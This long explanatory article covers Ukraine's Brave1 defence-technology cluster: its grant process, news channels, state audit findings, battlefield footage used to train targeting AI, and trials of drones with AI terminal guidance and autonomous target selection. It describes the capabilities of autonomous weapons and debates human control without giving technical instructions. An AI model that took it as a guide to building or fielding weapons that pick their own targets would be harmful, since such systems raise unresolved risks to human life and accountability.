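# Brave1: Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, its news channels and the development of autonomous weapons

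## What Brave1 is and what its news channels publish

Brave1 is a Ukrainian government platform that gives developers of military technology grants, testing, contacts with army units and a route to buyers. Officials also call it a defence-technology cluster. It opened on 26 April 2023, fourteen months into Russia's full-scale invasion, and by August 2026 it was working with more than 2,500 companies. Some of them build drones that use artificial intelligence to find or follow targets, and Brave1 publicly announces some of this work. Its website and social media are therefore a regular public source of information on how Ukraine is automating its weapons, but they are also publicity meant to attract applicants, investors and allies.

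### Founding and services

Six state bodies founded Brave1: the ministries of economy, defence, digital transformation and strategic industries, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, and the National Security and Defence Council. According to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023), their stated goal was to get Ukrainian technology to the front, support its developers and make the country a world leader in the field.

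Ukraine had fewer tanks, guns and infantry fighting vehicles than Russia, and within days of the invasion its soldiers were turning shop-bought drones into weapons. But an engineer with a promising device had to search for an institution willing to look at it, Kabachynskyi writes in *Inside Brave1, the Tech Hub Powering Ukraine's Battlefield Innovations*, an article for the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Brave1's founders wanted to give engineers a single point of contact.

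Officials wanted different things from Brave1. Yuliia Svyrydenko, then economy minister, hoped it would produce brands that would outlive the war, and cited Jeep and Ray-Ban Aviator as precedents. Serhiy Demedyuk, deputy secretary of the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, expected it to help with reconnaissance and offensive operations in cyberspace, according to the council's *Serhiy Demedyuk* (2023). *Brave1 launches fast-track membership for defense companies*, from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, reports that by 2025 makers of aerial drones and of land and sea robots had received the most funding.

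A developer registers on the Brave1 website and submits a project, which military experts assess. If their assessment is favourable, the developer can get a grant of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (about $12,000 to $200,000), help with testing, feedback from soldiers and introductions to investors. The later steps are certification, state orders and formal adoption by the armed forces. Kabachynskyi calls the process clear and streamlined.

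The review process depends partly on who funds the programme. A €3.3 million programme with European Union money took first-round applications from 1 December 2025 to 14 January 2026 and reviewed them through a compliance check, a defence assessment and a pitch. Only projects at technology readiness levels 5 and 6 could apply, which roughly means prototypes that work in realistic conditions but are not yet products. EEAS's *EU4UA Defence Tech* (2025), an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service, lists a selection committee from Brave1, the Ukrainian policy office BRDO, the EU's defence innovation office in Kyiv, the defence ministry and the General Staff, so both the funder and the army have a vote.

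Brave1 also starts with problems at the front and looks for someone to solve them. In the second half of 2025 it paid six companies to develop small air-defence missiles, with their launchers, seeker heads and radars, to use against Russia's jet-powered attack drones. The rules capped the cost of a launch at $20,000–25,000, while each drone costs $100,000–150,000. Brave1's chief executive, Andriy Hrytseniuk, gave these figures in a Forbes Ukraine interview, relayed in LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026).

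Foreign firms can join through the "Test in Ukraine" scheme. Airbus signed a memorandum on 1 July 2026 to bring its technologies into the scheme, and described the agreement as Brave1's first industrial strategic partnership with a Western company (Airbus, 2026).

### Who runs it

No Ukrainian legal act defines the term Brave1 or the limits of its use, as the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine (2025), the state auditor, pointed out. In practice the name covers a team and a set of programmes around the Innovation Development Fund, the state fund that signs and pays the grants. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Launch BRAVE1 Cluster for Defense Tech Development* reported on the eve of the launch that Brave1 was growing out of that fund, inside the digital ministry. The IT news site dev.ua dates the link later, reporting in *Top managers are being replaced at the Innovation Development Fund* (2025) that Brave1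 and the Ukrainian Startup Fund merged into the Innovation Development Fund in early 2025. Hrytseniuk, however, calls Brave1 a separate legal entity. The grant money still came through the digital ministry in 2026, when a January budget document from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2026) added to the fund's capital and listed Brave1 applications among the expected results.

Hrytseniuk took over as chief executive in the summer of 2025, when Nataliia Kushnerska left. He had worked in IT for more than twenty years, mainly in banking, before joining the digital ministry's team in 2023. He still held the post in September 2026, with Iryna Zabolotna as chief operating officer.

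Mykhailo Fedorov, who was digital minister while Brave1 grew, became defence minister on 14 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov highlights 22 key achievements of the Ministry of Defence* (2026). Brave1 remained under the digital ministry, at least on paper. In May the acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, offered to transfer it to the defence ministry, as dev.ua reported in *We are ready to transfer to them everything related to defense innovations*. In dev.ua's *Sooner or later it will happen*, Hrytseniuk agreed that the move was logical and said the question was "only a budget line under which ministry".

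President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov on 16 July, in a reshuffle that exposed a split between the military's old guard and its younger innovators, according to the Associated Press report in PBS News' *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up* (2026). Черненко (2026) reported that day, in *Федоров*, that Fedorov had said it was important to watch what would happen to the digital ministry and Brave1. A month later, Brave1 still answered to the digital ministry and worked very closely with the defence ministry, Zabolotna said in an interview of 18 August, 24 Канал's *Ми вже думаємо про наше майбутнє і про закінчення війни* (2026). Parliament voted in a new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, the next day, as Gwara Media's *Ukrainian parliament appoints Yevhenii Khmara* reported. Bornyakov, who had left the government in July, returned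 as chairman of Brave1's supervisory board. He wants grants to lead to serial supply for the army, and more private capital, according to dev.ua's *Oleksandr Bornyakov headed the Supervisory Board of the Brave1 cluster* (2026).

The budget line may matter more than Hrytseniuk allowed. In 2026 the defence ministry and the General Staff planned "competence centres" to collect data from the front and coordinate the technical requirements for weapons tenders. Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian arms makers, had assumed that Brave1 would do this job. He told РБК-Україна's *Чи стане Brave1 українською DARPA та чи буде зброя на фронті* (2026) that the ministry and the staff had instead built a separate structure, which by August still had no appointed heads. He still calls Brave1 the best thing to have happened in Ukrainian defence technology and a possible first step towards a Ukrainian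 version of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He does not explain why officials passed Brave1 over.

### A short vocabulary

Many of Brave1's announcements concern FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. They are often used as one-way weapons. Electronic warfare, which involves jamming or faking radio and satellite signals, can cut such a drone off from its pilot. Terminal guidance is one remedy. The pilot locks onto a target in the camera view, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight even if the link drops.

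With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Kushnerska listed "AI-enabled drones" among the markets that Brave1 had helped to create, but the phrase could have covered anything from terminal guidance to full autonomy. It helps to check which one an announcement means.

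### The channels

Brave1's website, in Ukrainian and English, is the application portal and the nearest thing to an archive. Developers use it to register and apply for grants, and foreign readers get a selection of news. In May 2025 the top item on the English news page was Brave1's *Ukrinform* (2025), which carries the name of Ukraine's state news agency and announces the opening of Brave1 Market, the online catalogue from which military units order equipment. The next item was also from Ukrinform, an interview with Kushnerska, then the director. In the original, Ukrinform's *ShaBlia turrets, Rys platforms, Liut combat robot*, the agency reported that Brave1 participants had created about 80% of the defence technology in use at the front. That claim came from Brave1's own director, so although it appeared on Brave1's site under the agency's name, it is not outside confirmation.

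Ukrainian officials often break news on Telegram, but the posts that reporters pick up may come from a minister's account. Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), for example, took its figures on Brave1 Market orders from Fedorov's personal channel while he was defence minister. He has since lost that position, so anyone who followed him for official news needs another source. None of the news reports named in this section quotes a post from Brave1's own Telegram channel, so the channel's reach and how often it posts remain open questions here.

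Ukraine's digital ministry announced Brave1's launch in a Facebook message aimed at Ukrainians, which invited any person, start-up or company to submit an idea. Mezha, the technology site of the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, based its April 2023 story on that message.

Brave1 uses LinkedIn to reach a different audience, evidently investors and foreign manufacturers. It publishes a newsletter there in English. The fourth issue, published on 23 October 2023, covered an international arms-industry forum in Kyiv with 252 companies from 30 countries. A later post shared Zabolotna's thoughts from Eurosatory, the arms fair near Paris, about taking Ukrainian technology to world markets.

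The defence ministry now also publishes Brave1 news on its own site. None of this coverage gives subscriber numbers for the feeds. The Ukrainian news outlet NV collects its stories on the subject on a tag page, *Brave1 defense cluster*, which gives a sense of how much reaches readers of English. The page shows seven items between August 2025 and August 2026, most of them about new weapons, including a drone interceptor, a guided bomb with a 250-kilogram warhead and a jam-resistant FPV drone. Another item covers a joint programme with NATO. None covers grant rules or deadlines, which are a large part of Brave1's work.

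### Brave1 Chat, and how the news of it travelled

Brave1 also has Brave1 Chat, a closed community inside Delta, the Ukrainian military's system for sharing a live picture of the battlefield. Only verified military personnel can enter. Brave1 announced the chat on social media in 2025, after Brave1 Market opened at the end of April, and two Ukrainian outlets published their own versions of the announcement.

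Mezha's *Brave1 created a space in Delta to share technology solutions* stays close to the original. It quotes at length Brave1's explanation that it created the chat because units had no secure way to get verified information about new technology and give feedback. It then lists four uses: learning about technologies and manufacturers, following plans, events and test results, talking to the Brave1 team, and offering feedback. It even repeats the invitation to join "at the link", although its audience is civilian and Delta is a closed military system. The only fact Mezha added, taken from a deputy defence minister, was that a NATO country had asked to import Delta.

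Militarnyi's *Delta system has a chat for information exchange* paraphrases more and adds more, including background on Brave1 Market and its thousand or so products, which helps newcomers. Its headline and first sentence describe an exchange between manufacturers and the military, but the article later says that access is limited to verified soldiers, who deal with the Brave1 team. On that description, manufacturers are discussed in the chat but do not take part in it. Someone who read only the headline would think that engineers and soldiers now talked directly over a secure line.

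Neither outlet quoted a soldier who had used the chat, gave a number of members or asked anyone outside Brave1 whether it was secure or needed. That is normal for a short news item about a new chat room, and both outlets made clear that the information came from Brave1. But it would be a mistake to count the two articles as two independent sources.

Some news passes through more than one outlet. In July 2026 BlackSeaNews' *У Швеції планують запустити аналог українського кластера Brave1* reported Swedish plans for a copy of Brave1, citing Militarnyi's report of what Fedorov had said after meeting Sweden's defence minister. On 6 November 2026 Ukrinform's *Міноборони та Brave1 масштабують технологію групового керування дронами, стійку до РЕБ* passed on a defence ministry announcement about controlling cargo delivery drones in groups. The drones take off one after another and fly to a set point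 without GPS, which the ministry says makes them invulnerable to jamming. The trade paper Компьютерное Обозрение's *Мініоборони та Brave1 розпочали масштабування технології групового керування для фронтової логістики* (2026) carried the same announcement.

### What the feeds are good for

Brave1's news channels are reliable for dates, rules and official priorities. If Brave1 announces that a competition has opened, it has, and the stated eligibility terms will apply. The priorities it announces are almost as reliable, because Brave1 also distributes the funding. Readers can follow the direction of Ukrainian policy by comparing these priorities over time. In April 2025 the list included rockets, lasers, drone swarms, naval drones and defences against Shahed drones. By the summer of 2026 the emphasis had shifted to battlefield robotics, artificial intelligence and "weapons based on new physical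 principles", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*.

Some companies take a Brave1 grant and never deliver the product, and some of these cases end in lawsuits. This came up in dev.ua's interview with Hrytseniuk, *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, but an organisation is unlikely to report it in its own newsletter. Official summaries of criticism can also be selective. When the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine, the state auditor, reported on Brave1 in 2025, *Accounting Chamber* (2025), from the defence ministry's news agency ArmyInform, relayed Fedorov's message that the grants had proven effective. The auditors did credit the programme with technological results, but in the same passage they listed management shortcomings, beginning with the lack of a proper strategy or legal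 basis before 2025.

Brave1 withholds some information deliberately, and reasonably so. Brave1 Market keeps its most sensitive entries in a closed catalogue that only verified soldiers can open. Soldiers also receive test results through Brave1 Chat, so the figures that would settle many public arguments about these drones may well exist but be unavailable to outsiders.

Published figures about Brave1 often give a count without the total needed to interpret it. UNN's *Reconnaissance aircraft, attack drones, and bombers on digital communication* opens by reporting that more than ten Ukrainian manufacturers had passed tests under jamming. The opening summary doesn't give the number that entered, and the result is much more encouraging if it was twelve than if it was a hundred. Reports of Brave1's size also differ. The August interview with Zabolotna put it at more than 2,500 companies. Ten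 days later an admiring opinion piece, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It’s Paying Off*, put it at "over 300". Perhaps one figure covers every company that ever registered and the other only an active core, but the gap is large enough that it is worth checking what any Brave1 statistic counts before repeating it.

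## How Brave1 spends money and shares data, and what state auditors found

Brave1's financial figures are the easiest to check. The Innovation Development Fund, which signs and pays the grants, follows published rules, and state auditors have examined how it applied them in 2024 and the first half of 2025. They found that some of the equipment it paid for was being used by soldiers in combat. They also found that the Fund could not properly measure its results and that its board could reject applicants without giving a reason.

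### From application to payment

The Fund's grant regulation of May 2024 gives the most detailed public description of the process. The Fund has since raised the grant amounts and amended some rules, but the regulation's sequence of steps is still a good guide.

A developer registers a product with Brave1 and puts it through a defence review, which gives it an overall score and a separate readiness score. In 2024 a product needed at least four points on both for a grant of 500,000 hryvnias (UAH), and at least five on both for the maximum of UAH 2 million. The developer then applied for the grant with a budget covering one to six months and a list of targets. Fund staff checked the paperwork, usually within two working days.

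Next, three anonymous experts marked the application out of ten. Half the marks were for how much the grant would advance the product and half for whether the targets were achievable. Applications averaging below six were rejected. Those averaging six or more went to the Fund's Supervisory Board, which decided by a majority of its full membership. Successful applicants had twenty working days to hand in their documents, then signed a contract, received the money in a separate bank account and reported on how they spent it. They could not spend it on live weapons or ammunition, and salaries could not exceed half the budget unless the experts agreed to an exception.

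The military assessment therefore comes first, and the later experts mostly assess whether the money will achieve what the applicant promises. According to the Accounting Chamber's 2026 follow-up document, the Fund has since published a summary of the defence review, which covers scientific novelty, technical level, and the readiness of the project and its developer. Neither list of criteria mentions how much control a person keeps over the finished weapon, even for drones that pick their own targets.

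### Grant sizes, and how much goes to AI

Brave1 later added grants of UAH 4 million and UAH 8 million. The UAH 4 million grant required an overall score of at least six and a readiness score of at least five, according to The Odessa Journal's *Brave1 increases grants for defense developments*. The UAH 8 million grant required at least seven points, according to TechUkraine's *Powering Up Innovation*. In 2026 grants still ranged from UAH 500,000 to UAH 8 million, but officials now said the amount depended on the product's technology readiness level. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* also announced 53 priorities in nine areas.

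Much larger awards are coming, although the ministry has described them in two incompatible ways. In that announcement, "more than UAH 100 million" is the total for a set of planned competitions, on subjects that include humanoid robots, laser air defence and Ukrainian-made radars. In the Ministry of Defence's account of the Brave1 Advantage event, more than UAH 100 million is the amount for each project. The second version looks more likely, because makers of ballistic and anti-drone missiles could already apply for over UAH 100 million in September 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 grant program* (2025). The six companies that won a 2026 competition to produce explosives are also sharing UAH 620 million of state money, or about UAH 103 million each on average.

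It is impossible to tell from the published accounts how much of this money goes to AI. The 2024 budget report of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Звіт про виконання паспорта бюджетної програми на 2024 рік*, sorts that year's 289 contracts into fourteen categories. Aerial drones account for 68 and land and sea robots for 66, but there is no category for AI, and a drone with target-recognition software would presumably be counted with the other drones. The priorities are more informative. In July 2025 Fedorov, then digital minister, promised a grant programme for AI-based drones, and the 2026 list includes swarming systems and autonomous drones.

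The EU's €3.3 million programme pays up to €150,000 per project, enough for 22 grants at the maximum. Its first round was for fast interceptor drones and radars. The EEAS announcement quotes Fedorov as saying that the maximum is twice the standard Brave1 grant. At about 49.5 hryvnias to the euro, though, it is worth UAH 7.4 million, slightly less than the UAH 8 million Brave1 was already offering its best-rated projects.

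A separate scheme, BraveTech EU, is more explicit about autonomy. Its challenges include one-way attack drones and "decentralized swarm coordination with minimal operator involvement", according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Grants of up to €120,000*. The European Commission funds the scheme. Brave1 helps assess applications and sends experts to join the jury at trials in Germany and Romania.

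### Hackathons

Brave1 also holds short engineering contests, but few of the documented ones involve much autonomy or AI. At a three-day "Jammer Hackathon" held with the investment fund D3, more than 25 teams looked for ways to disable the commercial drones that Russian forces use most, according to The Odessa Journal's *A hackathon was held in Ukraine to create anti-drone solutions*. Brave1's first student challenge, "Drone with Paws", drew 33 teams. They built prototypes of a mechanical attachment that lets an FPV drone perch on a raised surface without using power, according to EMPR.media's *Ukrainian Students Create FPV Drone Attachments During Brave1 Challenge*.

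Two hackathons more closely related to autonomous weapons had other organisers. The defence ministry ran "Onslaught of Machines", which called for software to recognise and lock onto targets, among other things, and gave twelve winning teams $10,000 each (Opanasenko, *The Ministry of Defense announced the winners of the first drone hackathon*). The Snake Island Institute sponsored a four-day hackathon in Kyiv in November, where autonomous interception was one of the tasks. Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv's first-ever hackathon delivers an anti-drone radar* took its headline from one result, a cheap radar.

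In June 2026 the government created "Brave 1 International", a format for hackathons and competitions that the Fund runs jointly with a foreign government or its representative. One recipient can get up to UAH 900 million, more than a hundred times the largest ordinary grant. Under Cabinet resolution 829, the foreign partner chairs the selection council and nominates half its members. Ukraine's ordinary 2021 procedure for testing weapons does not apply to the trials.

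### Brave1 Market and e-points

A company that finishes a product with the help of a grant still needs buyers. Rozouvan and Barton reported for the defence publisher Janes, in *Ukraine's Brave1 launches 'Amazon-style' marketplace for purchasing defence equipment*, that Brave1 Market's catalogue had a category for AI-based technology when it opened. Prices ranged from a few dollars for propellers and antennas to UAH 19.3 million (about $465,000) for a drone system.

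Units can order equipment with e-points, which they earn for confirmed hits on enemy targets. By 5 December 2025 they had used points to order 148,000 items worth UAH 8.5 billion, according to UNN. The average was about UAH 57,000 an item, so most of the orders must have been for small drones and parts. The total is also more than the UAH 5.8 billion that Brave1 gave out in grants over its first three years. For a company that makes cheap drones in quantity, orders placed with points are probably worth more than grants. The points may also encourage autonomy without anyone planning it. If terminal guidance raises a unit's hit rate, the unit earns more points and has every reason to use them to order more drones with terminal guidance.

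The objection to rewarding strikes with points is that it turns killing into a game. A crew short of drones might attack the targets worth the most points and neglect the ones its commander most needs destroyed. UNN's summary of a Guardian report in November 2025 called the scheme a "viral" gaming system. Fedorov defended it mainly on speed, since a unit could have its equipment within weeks of ordering. That is a real benefit to soldiers, but it doesn't answer the objection. Counting only confirmed hits addresses false claims but leaves the incentive in place. A better reply is that the army can set the points for each type of target so that crews earn the most by following orders. How well that works depends on the points chosen, and it won't satisfy anyone who objects to rewarding deaths at all.

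### Battlefield footage as training data

On 12 March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted resolution 310, which lets companies and foreign defence bodies train AI models on footage from the war. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said no country had done this before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). Software has to learn from pictures to recognise a tank from a moving drone, and Ukraine has more recent ones than anyone else.

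The platform is called Avengers Labs. The defence ministry centre that developed the Delta battlefield system built it, and it does not belong to Brave1. In August 2026 it held five million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Companies apply for access by writing to the ministry, which has 30 days to check their eligibility and any links with Russia. Access is free for Ukrainian firms. The rules forbid copying or extracting the footage, according to the law firm Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). Developers submit their code and train their models inside the platform.

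Brave1 has a smaller collection of its own, the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry says the collection consists mainly of visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed drones, which companies use to train interceptors. News stories sometimes treat the Dataroom and Avengers Labs as one platform, but the difference matters ethically because Avengers Labs also has pictures of people, whereas a model trained on the Dataroom's Shahed images learns to find machines.

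Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs on 24 August 2026. Three start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, joined the pilot projects. The first project turns buried fibre-optic cables into an AI-enabled sensor to protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The technology could later be used at airports, prisons and railways. The announcement does not explain how Ukrainian data relates to this project. Another project is exploring low-power chips for drones and robots. A month later the British defence ministry opened the Avengers data to up to twelve firms for training drone-swarm models, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine Avengers Battlefield Dataset to Twelve Firms* (2026).

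Some of the footage shows attacks on people, such as a soldier jumping or a driver swerving to escape a drone. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports unease about this, including the Red Cross's opposition to automated targeting without human oversight. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, responded that the AI recommends a strike but the decision "ultimately lies with the operator", and that developers cannot copy the data.

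Manuel Herranz, who runs the data company Pangeanic, thinks a secure platform solves only part of the problem. His *Battlefield Data for AI* argues that a model retains what it learned from the video when it leaves the platform, even if the video never leaves Kyiv, and that collecting footage lawfully in wartime does not permit every later use of it. He also wants the originals preserved because some may be evidence of war crimes. His company sells what he calls ethical data, so he has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but the British pilot is close to the kind of later use that concerns him. Within months of the March decision, a British base was about to use a product developed with Ukrainian war data to watch for protesters.

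Myronenko's assurance about the operator is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's own description of the models' uses. One use is terminal guidance. In another, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could mean either attacking or reporting back and waiting for approval.

### The audit of December 2025

The Accounting Chamber approved its audit of the Ministry of Digital Transformation and the Innovation Development Fund on 26 December 2025. The audit covered 2024 and the first half of 2025. In that time the Fund received UAH 3,405.8 million, according to the Accounting Chamber. The Fund financed 437 contracts worth UAH 745 million under the Brave1 grant programme and signed ten contracts worth UAH 2,246.6 million through competitions.

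The average Brave1 grant was therefore about UAH 1.7 million, and the average competition award was about UAH 225 million, some 130 times as much. Most of the deals were small grants for start-ups, but three quarters of the contract money went to just ten deals.

The auditors mostly criticised how the Fund was managed. Between 1 January 2024 and 24 February 2025 it signed 329 contracts, worth UAH 507 million, before its grant regulation formally set any goals or priorities. Experts scored the applications, but the board had the right to ignore the scores and to refuse funding without giving reasons. The Fund had not published its assessment method, had kept no record of some pitches, and had not followed its own rules when financing some projects. Its contracts protected the state's security interests only while a project was running.

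The auditors also reported that the programme had met between 25% and 85% of its targets. This range seems to come from the ministry's budget report for 2024, which gives a clearer and less alarming picture.

| Target for 2024 | Planned | Achieved | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant competitions held | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Contracts signed | 564 | 289 | 51% |
| Applications approved | 560 | 337 | 60% |
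| Approved projects that received money | 100% | 84.9% | 85% |

The ministry gave two main reasons for the shortfall. A cyberattack on state registers on 19 December 2024 held up 49 contracts, but even with those the total would have been 338, or 60% of the plan. The second reason, which explains more of the shortfall, is that in September the board had moved money from ordinary grants to a competition the military had asked for, where each award was far larger. This decision to back fewer, bigger projects may well have been right. The four figures can't show whether it was, because they measure contracts and spending, not what the weapons did. The auditors made much the same complaint about the programme's quality indicators.

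The official summary that ArmyInform relayed misleadingly attributed to the Accounting Chamber the view that the grant programme "has proven its effectiveness". The chamber's published conclusions mention "real practical achievements", but they also state that unclear targets and weak reporting make it difficult to assess what the funded projects achieved. The auditors therefore can't have found that the programme was proven effective. In its own press statement, quoted in dev.ua's *Does the Accounting Chamber have any complaints*, the chamber stressed the need for clearer regulation and better selection of projects.

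The lead auditor, Hennadiy Plis, was more positive when he presented the findings to parliament's digital committee on 10 February 2026. He said he had audited several other state funds and that this one's way of distributing money could be an example to other institutions. He also told the committee that recipients had held UAH 359 million of grant money for long periods, a finding the published summary leaves out. According to the committee's transcript, no member asked him a question.

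The comparison may set a low standard. A separate audit of the army's drone purchases, which did not cover Brave1, found that more than half of the state contracts with Ukrainian manufacturers broke procurement law, according to the Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Інформаційне повідомлення про виконання рішення Рахункової палати від 06.03.2026 № 8-1* (2026). Most of that audit is secret.

### What the Fund corrected

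By mid-May 2026 the Fund had carried out seven of the eight recommendations addressed to it, and the digital ministry one of its three, according to the Accounting Chamber, which relied on information from the two bodies. Board members now receive applications at least four working days before they meet, and the Fund records pitches and keeps the recordings for three years. Developers can no longer split the cost of one item between several applications. New contracts require them to create jobs, to report when production starts, and to give 30 days' notice before agreeing to transfer their technology abroad. The ministry replaced the spending-based indicators in its budget programme.

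Repairs to the websites were still under way, as were two changes to government rules. One change, on who should set the priorities for military innovation, was on hold until the Fund was transferred to the defence ministry. The digital ministry had agreed to the transfer in March.

The Accounting Chamber also marked its recommendation to limit the board's discretion as done, which is more doubtful. The auditors had asked for the regulation of the Brave1 grant programme to require the board to give reasons. The Fund added that requirement only to the rules of competition number 6, where the board must now explain and record any decision to reject a project that scored higher than others. In June the government went further and required funding decisions in Brave1 competitions to be based on the selection commission's assessment. Neither change requires the board to give reasons for refusing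 an ordinary grant, and ordinary grants made up 437 of the 447 contracts in the audit.

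## What trials and front-line reports show about autonomous drones

The auditors could establish what Brave1 paid for, but not how well the weapons worked. The evidence on performance is incomplete and comes from range trials, manufacturers and soldiers. At least one pilot says a hit would have been impossible without terminal guidance, and the defence ministry wants to buy more drones that have it. But the ministry's public figures don't show how often these drones hit their targets in combat, and some of the highest reported hit rates come from people who sell them.

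### How terminal guidance works

The pilot flies the drone to the target area as usual. When a target such as a truck or bunker appears, the pilot locks onto it while the picture is still good, and the software tracks it from there, even if jamming or a hill cuts the link. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls this by its common name, "last-mile targeting", and compares the lock to the focus tracking on a digital camera.

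In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare the drones' autonomy to an aircraft's autopilot. The pilot flies the drone manually until the last few hundred metres, where the link is most likely to fail, and then hands over control.

The simplest trackers follow a patch of contrast in the image, and can lose a vehicle when it drives into shadow because the patch no longer looks the same. Better ones are trained on footage to recognise vehicles. A pilot with the call sign Mex told the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that his system recognised motorcycles and cars, and would adjust to a car if he placed the marker during the approach, two or three kilometres away. He had recently attacked what looked like a Russian tank from 20 kilometres.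 He said that without the guidance, "we simply could not hit it".

### Other kinds of autonomy

Some "AI drones" use AI to navigate without satellites, by comparing the ground below with stored images. This gets a drone to the right area despite jamming but does not choose targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes such systems, said image matching was "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well".

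Other software assigns routes, roles and timing to a group of drones so that one operator can manage several. The Ukrainian company Swarmer trained its software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions. Units using it usually fly three to eight drones at once, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, who don't consider this a true swarm. The soldiers they interviewed were cautious about larger groups, and the study lists unreliable links, overloaded networks and cost among the obstacles. The group control for cargo drones that the ministry announced in November 2026 is also this kind of coordination, since the drones deliver supplies to a set point.

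With independent target selection, the software picks the target instead of the pilot, though a person may still have to approve the choice. The HX-2, a drone from the German company Helsing, can find a target by itself but waits for the pilot to confirm it. The Bumblebee, from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua.

Kostiuk and colleagues found that people in Ukraine call any platform with basic autonomous functions "autonomous", so a count of autonomous systems may consist largely of drones that follow a target the pilot has selected.

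### The September 2026 trial

On 8 September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 announced what they called the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario. Seven companies took part, with multirotor drones larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kilograms. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement, according to its *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

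It is a sensible test. The target moved, every team faced the same task, and the organisers published the pass mark. But three attempts are very few. Suppose that each attempt hits with probability *p*, independently of the others. A team passes if it hits three times, which has probability *p*³, or exactly twice, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Added together, that is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. (A team that hits with its first two drones can stop there, but its chance of passing is the same.)

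| Chance of a hit on each attempt | Chance that one team passes | Chance that at least six of seven such teams pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 80% | 90% | 84% |

A drone that hits half the time therefore has an even chance of being recommended. One that hits 80% of the time fails one trial in ten, so the seventh company's product may be no worse than the rest. A buyer choosing between these companies learns very little from the results.

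The overall result of six passes out of seven is more informative. Seven drones that each hit half the time would produce six or more passes only about one time in sixteen, so the typical product probably did better than that on the range. But the result is compatible with a raw hit rate on the day of anywhere from 57% to 90%. To destroy a hundred vehicles, a unit would need about 175 drones at the bottom of that range and 110 at the top. The calculation also probably overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats attempts as independent. Flights by one team on one day probably share weather, light and settings, so they will tend to succeed or fail together.

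The ministry did not publish the number of hits, which would have narrowed the range. It also left out the companies' names, the vehicle's speed and the weather, and did not mention jamming or decoys. Taking the pilot's hands off the controls imitates the loss of steering that jamming causes, but at the front the video may also break up before the pilot can see a target clearly enough to lock onto it. Secrecy may explain some of the omissions, since Russia would like to know which decoys work, but the total number of hits would reveal much less.

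It is also unclear whether the pilot or the software chose the vehicle. According to the ministry's English text, the drone had to "detect and acquire" it. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* says the drone had to acquire it independently. Either description could fit software that found the vehicle itself or software that kept tracking it after the pilot had locked on. With only one vehicle, the difference would hardly affect the score, but it matters a great deal to the argument about human control.

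In an earlier Brave1 trial that did include jamming, eight Ukrainian manufacturers flew new long-range FPV drones up to 25 kilometres and attacked targets under several types of electronic warfare, according to Prus, in *Ukraine tests new long-range FPV drones as Brave1 accelerates battlefield deployment*. "Some" completed the full cycle. The organisers withheld details of the technology, and nothing in the report indicates that the drones steered themselves. Brave1 described the later trial as including autonomy but did not mention jamming, so neither trial was reported to combine the two, as a public test of terminal guidance would have to.

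Prus also reports that the ministry directs 80% of its funding for unmanned systems to the most effective ones, judged by battlefield performance data, so officials evidently have combat results for at least some of these drones.

### How widely units use it

In an early count, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found about 10,000 AI-guided drones, or 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, but cautioned that the real total could be much higher. She estimated that the army wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, and Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this would be about a million drones.

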